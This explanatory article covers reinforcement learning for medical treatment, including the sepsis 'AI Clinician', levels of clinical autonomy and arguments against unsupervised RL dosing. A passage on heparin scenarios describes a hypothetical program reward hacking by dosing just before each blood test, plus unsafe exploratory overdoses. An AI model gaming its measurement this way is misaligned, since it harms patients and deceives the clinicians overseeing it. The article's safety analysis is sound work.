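# Why fully autonomous reinforcement learning is judged unfeasible in medicine, and when some autonomy may be acceptable

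## Reinforcement learning applied to treatment decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring the largest total reward over time. It produced the programs that beat top human players at Go. Researchers have since applied it to medical treatment, where the actions are drug doses, ventilator settings or the timing of an intervention, and the reward is a number that represents the patient's recovery. Many of them think such a program should not treat patients without human involvement. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*. Their view of RL was somewhat favourable, but they concluded that these models should support clinical judgement, not replace it.

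### One patient with sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an abnormal response of the body to infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, so the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids until they brought no further improvement and only then starting vasopressors. They still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

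A 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, for example, might enter intensive care with sepsis, low blood pressure, a racing heart and low urine output. RL treats her illness as a Markov decision process, a repeating loop that *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) explains to intensive-care doctors. The *state* is her current condition, as far as the measurements capture it. The *action* is the fluid and vasopressor she receives over the next few hours. Her condition afterwards is the next state. Nobody can predict it exactly, so the model assigns a *transition probability* to each state she might reach. Liu and colleagues compare these probabilities to a prognosis. The *reward* scores the result, and the loop repeats from her new condition.

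A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state. It resembles a clinical protocol but can account for many more details of the individual patient.

"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the patient got there. If two patients have the same readings but one has been getting worse for two days, the model will treat them alike unless the description of the state includes that history.

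### The return

A dose that lifts the blood pressure this afternoon may harm the kidneys by the weekend. An RL program therefore scores an action by its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step and r₁ is the reward at the next. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Only the present step counts when γ is 0, and distant outcomes count almost as much as near ones when γ is close to 1.

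If the only reward is +100 for survival, fourteen steps from now, then with γ = 0.99 it is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁴ now, or about 87. With γ = 0.5 it is worth less than 0.01, so whether the patient lived would have almost no effect on the program's current decision.

Since the course of the illness is uncertain, what matters is the average return over all the courses it might take. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define the *value* of a state s under a policy π in this way:

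V^π(s) = E[G | start in state s, then follow π]

E means the expected, or average, amount. If the woman has an 80% chance of surviving, and death equally far in the future scores −100, discounted to −87, the value of her state is 0.8 × 87 − 0.2 × 87, or about 52. Treatment that raised her chance of survival to 90% would raise that value to about 70. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest value in every state.

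### How this differs from a diagnostic program

Most medical AI in use makes predictions, whereas reinforcement learning chooses actions. A diagnostic classifier, for example, learns from images that experts have labelled, such as retinal photographs with and without diabetic damage, and then labels new ones. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting "what will happen" from deciding "what should be done".

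The first practical difference between reinforcement learning (RL) and image classification is that treatment changes the patient, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next. If an RL program recommends too much fluid for a patient with sepsis at noon, and the patient receives it, the program will have to choose its next action at four o'clock for a patient whose condition has changed as a result. Both errors and good decisions can therefore build on earlier ones.

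It is also hard to judge whether an AI's treatment recommendations are correct. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) point out that studies of diagnostic AI can usually measure accuracy against an established gold standard, but that none exists for managing blood pressure and circulation in sepsis. Doctors vary widely in the treatment they give, and decades of research have not settled who is right.

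For this reason, RL programs use treatment records to estimate which choices tended to precede survival, and favour those choices. A program that learned to predict the usual prescription from the same records would also reproduce the usual mistakes. This distinction is less clear in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a medication system whose training rewarded survival and also kept the program close to what doctors had prescribed. Frommeyer and colleagues describe a study of 13,762 patients with coronary heart disease in which the RL policy closely resembled clinicians' behaviour and did not significantly lower hospital mortality.

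### How the AI Clinician was built

A team led from Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, the best-known RL system for sepsis, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, October 2018). They built it from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They used 17,083 admissions of adults who met the international sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction. They excluded patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, because decisions at that stage no longer aim at survival and would have distorted what the program learned.

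The team extracted 48 variables from each admission, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment given. The data ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps. Within each step, the team averaged multiple heart-rate readings and added up urine output. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar four-hour snapshots into 750 patient states. Each sequence ended in one of two additional states, death or discharge.

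The actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Level 1 is no drug, and levels 2 to 5 are the quartiles of the doses doctors had given.

| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

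The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a certain combination 40 times to patients in one state, and ten of those patients were in a particular second state four hours later, the estimated probability was a quarter. The team discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times and let the program choose only among actions that doctors had taken fairly often. About five months after publication, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered critics with more detail on this restriction in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often than that in the other 237, nearly a third.

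The same reply describes a check on the transition table. The team simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. The model therefore reproduced mortality under ordinary treatment, but this is no evidence that it can predict the results of treatments doctors seldom gave.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A reward for good blood pressure would have given the program much faster feedback, but Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatment that improved short-term readings led to worse survival. They set γ at 0.99 so that late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones. They were less confident about the four-hour step, which they called "quite coarse", a compromise between the data they had and the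 speed at which these patients can change.

An algorithm called policy iteration then computed the policy. It uses Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.

1. Start with a random policy.
2. Calculate Q for every state and every permitted action.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the highest Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no action changes.

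The team built 500 models from different groupings of the data, using a random 80% of the Boston admissions for each and the remaining 20% to compare them. They chose the model whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. Then they tested it on a second American database, the eICU Research Institute's, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units. Because that database does not record survival at 90 days, they used death in hospital instead.

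On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. The program's policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. Both estimated values come from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from other decision-makers' choices to estimate how well a new policy would do. Critics have disputed how far the estimates can be relied on.

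The AI Clinician is now a historical system. In 2019 its makers called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for *closed-loop control*, in which a machine adjusts treatment automatically from continuous measurements. They had imagined software that reads the electronic record and suggests a dose to a doctor. Nagendran and colleagues, from the same group, wrote in 2023 that prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was still under way.

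Later research still used its design as a template. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) used records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania, with the same four-hour steps, five-by-five grid and goal of 90-day survival. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also includes RL among the main approaches to fluid treatment.

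### Online and offline learning

The AI Clinician computed its treatment policy from records of past cases, without trying any treatments on patients. This is *offline learning*, in which the program cannot give a new dose to see what happens. Popular accounts of RL as trial and error are therefore misleading when applied to the AI Clinician. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* explained that the program tries actions at random and learns which ones earn the payoff.

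*Online learning* is the arrangement that the popular picture fits. The program acts on real patients or users, and each outcome changes its later decisions. In Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, the program revises its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state, s′. The third is the old estimate. The program moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the first two terms. If patients do better than expected after a dose, the estimated value of that dose rises.

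This only works if the program sometimes tries actions that do not currently look best, which is called *exploration*. Otherwise it would never find out that one of them was better. Yu and colleagues describe a simple form in which the program usually takes the action with the highest Q but, with a small probability ε (epsilon), picks one at random. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions, so with ε at 5% a patient would receive about one randomly chosen dose on average.

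A program can explore freely on simulated patients instead of real ones, such as a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin. The result is only as good as the model.

How a program learns does not determine how freely it acts. A hospital could connect a policy learned offline to an infusion pump and let it set doses unsupervised, or it could run a program that learns online and have a nurse approve every dose.

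### Where medical RL is used

Frommeyer and colleagues searched three medical databases for work published from January 2014 to December 2024, found 1,594 articles and kept 46. Most of the 46 concern critical care or endocrinology (chiefly diabetes), and others cluster in oncology and behavioural health. Critical care and diabetes suit RL because intensive-care monitors and glucose sensors supply frequent, regular measurements, and RL needs a great many of them.

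In critical care, RL has mostly been applied to dosing. Liu and colleagues counted 21 studies between 2010 and October 2019, of which 16 dealt with dosing. Three dealt with timing, such as when to take a patient off a ventilator, one with the choice of drugs and one with target blood glucose. In diabetes, RL systems usually choose an insulin dose, and some also use glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Cancer researchers have used RL to schedule chemotherapy, to adjust radiation doses during treatment and to time the breaks in hormone therapy for prostate cancer.

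In behavioural health, a program called PowerED divided counsellors' time among patients according to their changing needs, and the patients' opioid misuse scores improved. Misallocating an hour of counselling is a much less serious error than giving the wrong dose of vasopressor.

Counts like these depend heavily on which topics the reviewers included and which databases they searched. Perera and colleagues included 246 articles from 2020 to 2025 alone, because they also covered diagnosis, surgical robots and hospital operations such as bed allocation. Frommeyer and colleagues covered only personalised treatment and did not search the engineering databases, where much of the technical work appears.

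The large number of studies does not mean that many patients have been treated this way. Frommeyer and colleagues report that RL-guided corticosteroid dosing in sepsis significantly reduced deaths in intensive care, but this result comes from an analysis of 23,106 admissions, not a trial. *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes* (2024), a systematic review of intensive care, found that every study reported that its policy outperformed the clinicians, but all the comparisons were retrospective and none showed that patients had done better.

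## What complete autonomy means and how the case against it is argued

A medical RL program acts autonomously if it treats a patient without anyone approving the treatment, and learns autonomously if it keeps revising its policy on real patients without anyone controlling the revisions. The AI Clinician did neither, but its fixed policy could have run an infusion pump alone without further learning.

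Engineers call a program *locked* when it no longer changes. *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British report from the National Engineering Policy Centre, notes that developers of diagnostic and precision-medicine systems lock them before deployment. A locked system always gives the same output for the same input, but one that learns during use may not, which makes it harder to validate.

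Under the Q-learning rule, a single outcome can change which treatment a program chooses. Suppose that, for patients in a certain state, a program estimates the value of dose A at 52 and dose B at 50, with a learning rate α of 0.1. It gives A, and the patient dies before the next decision, for a reward of −100. The value of A falls to 52 + 0.1 × (−100 − 52), or 36.8, so the next patient with the same readings gets B, even though the death may have had nothing to do with the dose. Any safety test completed before that death examined a policy the program no longer follows. A nurse who approves every dose might stop a bad one, but might not know that the policy has changed.

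### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) proposed a scale for autonomy in action. The group included safety engineers from the University of York and several of the AI Clinician's developers. They compared each level to a stage of self-driving and illustrated it with drug dosing.

| Level | Drug dosing | Who makes the final decision and bears responsibility |
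|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard care without AI | Human |
| 1 | Clinicians can see the AI's recommendation | Human |
| 2 | The AI changes doses while doctors continually check | Human |
| 3 | The AI changes doses and alerts a human when it is very uncertain | AI |
| 4 | The AI changes doses with no human backup | AI |

At level 1 the program is like satellite navigation. The team can ignore it and must be able to work without it, so a malfunction should do little damage. At level 2 the program's decisions take effect while an expert watches and can take over at any moment. Festor and colleagues place prototypes that control sedation during surgery at level 2. The anaesthetist sets a target drug concentration in the brain, and the machine adjusts the flow to reach it.

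They argue that a system is autonomous in a fuller sense when nobody has given it such a precise specification. The AI Clinician, for example, is given only a reward for survival, with no target blood pressure. This is why they think RL systems that could intervene on patients should count as autonomous, and why collecting safety evidence for them is harder than for a program that detects strokes on a scan.

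Nobody watches continuously at level 3, so the program has to hand decisions to a human when necessary, which is called *deferral*. This works only if the human can respond in time and the program detects the states in which its output may be wrong. It won't defer if it is confident in a wrong output. Festor and colleagues' medical example is a ventilator that adapts its support to the patient to speed up weaning.

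A level 4 system would have to handle every situation within its defined scope. Festor and colleagues judged this unrealistic for drug dosing with the technology of 2021, though better technology could change that. They also doubted whether such a system would ever be wanted in healthcare. That doubt could remain however much the technology improves, but they support it only with a reference to an earlier review.

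The danger of an autonomous system depends on its task as well as its level of autonomy. Festor and colleagues point out that a robot that mows a lawn badly does much less harm than a car that leaves its lane on a motorway. Similarly, Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that medical systems should require more evidence when their actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. A program that sends exercise reminders with no human backup may therefore need less evidence than one that adjusts vasopressors under a doctor's supervision.

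### Disagreement about the top level

Bitterman and colleagues had already adapted the car industry's levels to medicine in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020). Their five levels are data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. They asked who monitors the patient and responds to events, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow a range of patients and settings the system covers. A fully automated system would work alone in any medical setting. They thought such a system was unlikely to be safe in the near term, because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new field and population.

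Festor and colleagues' top level, level 4, doesn't require such breadth. A program that dosed vasopressors in a single intensive-care unit, with no doctor as backup, would meet it but fall well short of full automation as Bitterman and colleagues define it.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, uses the term in an even weaker sense. Medical agents are programs, mostly built on language and image models, that plan a task and operate other software to carry it out. The survey's three levels of autonomy are assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. A fully autonomous agent would run a whole imaging workflow, from checking scan quality to making a diagnosis and scheduling the follow-up, but would still call a human in exceptional cases. This is level 3 on Festor and colleagues' scale. Zhu and colleagues say no current system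 fully achieves even this.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of autonomy for medical language models, none of which includes unsupervised action. At the highest level, an agent might draft an order and queue it for a clinician to sign.

These differences also affect factual claims. Festor and colleagues classed an existing ventilator as level 3 in 2021, but the National Engineering Policy Centre said in 2023 that no healthcare system was operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. Both claims can be right only if weaning a patient from a ventilator doesn't count as an informed decision in a complex environment.

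For this sort of reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, recommends four separate descriptions instead of a single label: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The sedation machine can run for a long time without input, but the anaesthetist still sets its goal.

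The clearest definition of full autonomy in drug dosing is Festor and colleagues' level 4, in which the program acts on the patient and no human backup is available. The definition does not specify whether the program is locked or still learning.

### From "often infeasible" to "fundamentally" human

An early argument against fully autonomous RL came from outside medicine and concerned the learning process. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues described the ideal of fully autonomous learning, in which an engineer designs the reward function, the inputs and outputs, and the learning algorithm, and then only fixes bugs. They called this "often infeasible" because real problems are complex, reward functions are hard to specify, and dangerous outcomes limit exploration. Their examples were household robots, self-driving cars and Facebook's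 selection of news stories.

Their solution was a program that lets a human change what passes between the learner and the world. They illustrate it with a grid containing a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. When the learner tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move and sends the learner a penalty at least as large as the one for falling in. The learner never falls in, and it becomes less likely to try that move again. A doctor could in principle intercept a dangerous dose in the same way.

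Abel and colleagues also worked out how much the human needs to know. Suppose the human's estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth, and the human blocks any action that looks more than 2β worse than the one that looks best. The human might underestimate the truly best action by β and overestimate another by β, but this makes the best action look at most 2β worse, so it is never blocked. An allowed action can look up to 2β worse than the apparent best, and errors in the two estimates can add another 2β, so its true value is at most 4β below the optimum.

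On the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100, a doctor whose estimates were always within 5 points of the true value would block any dose that looked more than 10 points worse than the best. A dose that was actually 20 points worse could still reach the patient. Ignoring discounting, that would lower the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The proof also assumes the best possible treatment after the mistake, so several mistakes in a row could lower it further.

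In sepsis, where doctors disagree about the right treatment, nobody can guarantee that estimates will be that accurate. The proof also assumes that the learner sees the complete state, which no set of hospital measurements provides. Abel and colleagues used computer programs in place of human supervisors because the workload for people would have been huge and might have slowed training unacceptably. A hospital that had a person screen every exploratory dose would face the same problem.

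Later papers made a broader claim. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argued that RL always involves people, because someone has to choose the problem, define the states, actions and reward, and decide whether to use the result. He thought full autonomy in these tasks unlikely in the near future. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Taylor co-wrote, call RL "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop method and divide the human work into four phases:

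1. **Development.** Specialists define the problem, the states, the actions and the reward. For the AI Clinician, this included the choice of 90-day survival as the goal.
2. **Learning.** Experts give feedback, demonstrate good actions, advise the program or forbid certain actions. The AI Clinician had no live teacher, but its developers restricted it to actions that doctors had taken fairly often.
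3. **Evaluation.** Experts in the field inspect the learned policy, test its limits, and decide whether it is ready, needs more training or rests on a badly defined problem.
4. **Deployment.** Users decide where and how to apply the program. Developers decide whether it should keep learning, stay fixed or retrain when conditions change.

The phases can repeat. For example, if evaluation reveals a fault in the reward, the work returns to development. Retzlaff and colleagues also think people need explanations in every phase, though of different kinds: an engineer looking for an error can study a long explanation, while someone using the program at work needs a short one.

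None of this shows that a clinician must approve each dose. Retzlaff and colleagues say RL is a human-in-the-loop method "even when an agent eventually performs its task autonomously", so a level 4 dosing system could fit their description if people had designed, trained and tested it. Their running example is a forestry robot, not a medical system. *Human in the loop* can mean that a person shapes the learning, approves the actions or can stop them. Evidence that people must shape the learning does not show that they must also approve the actions or be able to stop them.

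The dependence on people matters for responsibility. *When Doctors and AI Interact* criticises the idea, implied by scales like Bitterman and colleagues', that responsibility shifts from doctor to designer as automation increases. It also questions whether medical AI can be called autonomous at all when so many people have directly or indirectly helped determine its instructions. The "AI" entry in the last column of Festor and colleagues' table has a similar weakness, since a program can't compensate a patient or lose a licence.

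### The argument in five premises

In medicine, the case against full autonomy draws on Abel and colleagues' reasons and adds others that are specific to patient care. It can take this form:

1. Learning by trial and error can harm patients.
2. Records of past treatment cannot certify a new policy.
3. The reward does not capture what patients value.
4. Nobody can check, consent to or answer for actions that have no explanation.
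5. A clinician supplies what is missing.

Therefore RL should treat patients only with a clinician involved.

The first two premises concern how a program gets its knowledge. If it experiments on patients, some will receive worse treatment so that it can learn (premise 1). If it relies on records, it may recommend actions that doctors rarely took, for which the records contain little evidence (premise 2). Premise 1 does not apply to a locked policy, and premise 2 is much weaker against a program that learns from its own carefully designed experiments. Simulated patients could in principle avoid both problems, but Festor and colleagues consider the lack of realistic human simulators a major limitation.

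Premise 3 would hold even if learning were perfect, because a program that maximises the wrong quantity does more damage as it gets better at maximising it. Zhao gives the example of a reward for short hospital stays, which can encourage premature discharge. He also does not think a large penalty is a safe way to rule out a forbidden treatment, because the program may still select the treatment if a larger gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

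The fourth premise combines three demands. A doctor wants to know whether a dose is a mistake, a patient wants to know what she is agreeing to, and a court or hospital wants to know who was at fault. An explanation that satisfies one might be useless to the others. Perera and colleagues list accountability, auditability and interpretability together as obstacles to autonomous RL, and conclude that responsible clinical use requires both explanations and human involvement.

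The conclusion depends heavily on premise 5. The first four, if true, are objections to RL treatment in general, and they would count equally against a supervised system if the supervisor made no difference. Premise 5 is also in tension with premise 4, because if nobody can check an unexplained dose, the supervising doctor can't either. A defender can reply that the doctor can still see the patient, ask what he wants, refuse an extreme dose and take responsibility for the result. This is plausible, but how often doctors catch a program's errors is an empirical question.

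Zhao adds that clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so the patient's treatment results from the joint policy of clinician and program. A trial of the supervised system would test this combination, so a good result would not show that either would do as well alone.

One way to resist the argument, without denying that RL has these faults, is to compare RL with ordinary care, which Festor and colleagues call level 0 and use as the baseline for both performance and safety. Ordinary doctors also give treatments of uncertain value and misjudge what patients want, so a faulty program could still be an improvement. Showing that it is one would require a comparison with those doctors, which the first four premises do not include.

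The other is to let AI handle some cases alone and leave the rest to clinicians, which *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes. The paper discusses an earlier proposal of this kind for image reading and objects that the software's confidence is not enough to decide which cases AI should handle, because the clinical context matters too. The five premises describe RL in general, but a hospital would be deciding about a particular task. They may hold for vasopressors in septic shock but not for a low-risk decision that staff can easily reverse.

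### What "unfeasible" can mean

Some writers who call autonomous RL unfeasible seem to mean that it is technically impossible. They must mean that nobody can show such a system is safe, since building one, for example by connecting a policy to a pump, is not the difficult part. Premises 1 and 2 support this reading because together they block the usual ways of getting evidence of safety. Yu and colleagues' warning that solutions which succeed elsewhere in RL may not transfer directly to healthcare also supports it.

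On this reading, the judgment that full autonomy is unfeasible is provisional. Zhao recommends starting with simulation and tests at other hospitals, then moving to silent deployment, in which the program runs without affecting care, and finally to limited advice and controlled trials. These steps could overcome much of premise 2, but they would still leave a gap below level 4, because a trial in which doctors can intervene doesn't show what would happen if they couldn't.

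The ethical reading is that autonomous RL would be wrong even if it were possible. Premise 1 is mainly an ethical objection, since a hospital could easily let a program try random doses, but patients would be harmed without having agreed to it. Premises 3 and 4 also support this reading, and more data would not resolve them. A program shown to prolong life on average might still give intensive care to a patient who would have preferred a shorter time at home. The strength of the objection depends on the action. Zhao accepts cautious online learning for a low-cost message, but says a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight.

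Autonomous RL could also be unfeasible because it is unlawful. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* applies this right to medicine and distinguishes systems that assist a professional, systems that decide but ask for human input in certain instances, and full automation. Premise 4, that someone must answer for the treatment, is the closest of the five to a legal argument. But a legal prohibition depends on the human's role in the decision, not on how well the program performs, so it could apply even to a program proved safer than doctors. Lawmakers could also lift it without any change in the technology.

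## The risks of learning by trial and error on patients

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it tries every action in every state repeatedly, in theory infinitely often. These trials are quick and harmless in a game or with a simulated robot, but in a hospital each one is a dose given to a patient.

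The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 state-dose pairs. A program learning from scratch would need 187,500 random doses to try each pair an average of ten times. If it made 18 decisions per patient over three days and chose 5% of doses at random, each patient would receive an average of 0.9 random doses. The program would therefore need about 208,000 patients, and more if some states were rare.

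About 60% of patients would receive at least one random dose during those three days, since the chance of receiving none is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%.

Some random doses would be reasonable, but if the program drew from all 25 combinations with equal probability, a fifth of them would include the highest level of vasopressor, whatever the patient's blood pressure. About one patient in six would get such a dose by chance at some point (1 − 0.99¹⁸). One random dose in 25 would withhold both fluid and vasopressor, possibly from a patient in shock.

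Some methods of exploration are less crude. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), a paper on treatment delivered by software, compares methods by their *regret*, the total benefit lost by not following the best policy from the start. With forced exploration, regret grows at a steady rate, so the ten-thousandth decision loses about as much benefit as the first. The paper's own method explores only where the program is uncertain enough that a better policy might still exist. Its average loss per decision shrinks over time, though early patients still bear most of the risk.

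### How a randomised trial differs

Under the simple 5% rule, a patient may be injured so that the program can treat later patients better. She would have to consent to this, and a patient in septic shock may be too ill to do so.

A conventional randomised trial assigns every participant's treatment by chance, not just 5% of doses, so randomness alone can't be the objection. *The ethics of clinical trials* points out that participants explicitly consent to give up individualised treatment decisions. They also risk getting the treatment that turns out to be inferior, which ethicists usually justify by *equipoise*. This originally meant the individual doctor's uncertainty. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman redefined it as genuine uncertainty among the relevant experts about the treatments' benefits and risks, according to Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel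 clinical trial designs in oncology*.

Whether exploration could meet this standard depends on which doses the program tries. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, argue that equipoise doesn't require experts to be evenly divided. If 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to their own patients, it can't be unethical to assign it to some patients at random. On this view, a sepsis program could vary doses within the range over which competent doctors disagree, which is fairly wide. It could not choose from all 25 combinations, because for many patients no reasonable group of doctors would choose some of them.

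Some trials already use response-adaptive randomisation, which shifts the odds of receiving each treatment towards the one that has done better so far, much as an RL program shifts towards the dose with the highest estimated value. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes the objection that unequal odds imply a preferred treatment, which makes it look unethical to assign anyone to the other one. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, considers shifting the odds only a partial remedy, since some patients still get the apparently inferior therapy. Baas and colleagues defend these designs, provided that the protocol specifies in advance how the data will change them.

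Researchers could write an RL program's learning rule into a trial protocol in the same way. The study would then have ethics review, consent, a limited set of treatments and an end date. A data safety monitoring board, which follows the results during the trial, could step in if patients were being harmed. Not all trials have such monitoring, however. Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomised trials published in leading journals before 2005, of which only 576 used a monitoring committee or interim analyses.

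Some ethicists reject equipoise altogether. Heynemann and colleagues report Franklin Miller and Howard Brody's view that investigators don't owe trial participants the same duty of treatment that doctors owe their patients. This would make exploration by a program easier to defend in a declared experiment, but not in ordinary care, where the patient has come to be treated.

Premise 1 is therefore a strong objection to unannounced exploration in routine treatment, but a much weaker one to exploration within a properly run trial. Some mobile-health programs already experiment with the messages they send users. Zhao notes that, for drugs, most researchers avoid exploration by learning from records.

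### Four heparin scenarios

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) imagined what could happen if a program that never stopped learning controlled a heparin infusion. Heparin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, so hospitals check its effect with aPTT, a blood test that measures clotting time. The program's goal is to keep the patient within the therapeutic range for as long as possible.

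In the unsafe exploration scenario, the program tries dangerously large single doses because they might bring the aPTT into range faster. Challen and colleagues ask how anyone would set limits that prevent an overdose and define which changes in strategy are safe to try.

In another example, the program discovers by chance that it can earn its reward by giving a pulse of heparin just before each blood test. The readings look good, but the patient's clotting is poorly controlled the rest of the time. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without achieving its purpose. The program is rewarded for the wrong thing because its goal was badly chosen, but it has to try a pulse before it can learn that pulses earn the reward.

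The other two scenarios involve problems that the reward does not measure. The program might manage the heparin so carefully that other medicines arrive late, or its new strategies might require inconveniently frequent and expensive aPTT tests. The extra testing affects the proposal to keep a human in the loop, because a hospital might be unable to afford the monitoring that would make exploration safe.

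All four scenarios are hypothetical. Challen and colleagues adapted them from a general list of AI safety problems and called them "merely theoretical" in medicine at the time, although researchers had seen such behaviour in test environments. The scenarios illustrate how trial and error could harm patients, but they are not evidence of how often it would.

### Limits on average harm

The standard technical reply is to give the program a second number to keep low as well as a reward to maximise. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action has a cost c, which measures harm or risk, and the program must solve this problem:

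maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The designer chooses d, the largest acceptable expected cost. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) prefer this limit to subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a penalty guarantees nothing unless its weight is tuned correctly.

The constraint's weakness is that it limits only the average cost, as the E indicates. Suppose a minor bleed costs 1, a fatal bleed costs 1,000, and the limit d is 1. Ignoring discounting, the constraint allows a policy that causes one minor bleed in each of 1,000 patients, but it also allows a policy that kills one patient and leaves the other 999 unharmed, because both have an average cost of 1.

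*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that designers usually set the limit on harm, d, above zero, which is incompatible with a rule that the program must never break. Setting d to zero would forbid all harm, but no policy could meet that limit because every treatment for septic shock carries some risk.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe several stricter limits:

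- A cap on every dose prevents a single massive overdose. Several permitted doses in a row can still add up to too much.
- A cap on the probability of death addresses the worst outcome directly. If the cap were 0.1%, the policy that kills one patient in 1,000 would still pass.
- A cap on *conditional value at risk* applies to the average cost among the worst-affected patients. For the worst 1% in the example, this is 1 under the first policy and 100 under the second, so it does tell them apart. It requires more specialised algorithms.

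Learning on real patients adds a further difficulty. In a common method, the program maximises r − λc, where λ is the weight given to harm, and adjusts λ as it learns. The weight rises when the expected harm exceeds the limit d and falls when it is below d. The program may therefore have to exceed the limit before it learns to stay within it. This does no damage in a simulator, but could injure a patient each time it happens on a ward.

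Averages also don't show which patients would have done better with another treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example of four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

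Li and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate from each outcome, so a designer can choose to give up that one point. But the harm rate compares two outcomes for the same patient, only one of which happens. They therefore have to assume how closely the two are correlated, which cannot be determined from any data, and they recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumptions.

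### Practice on simulated patients

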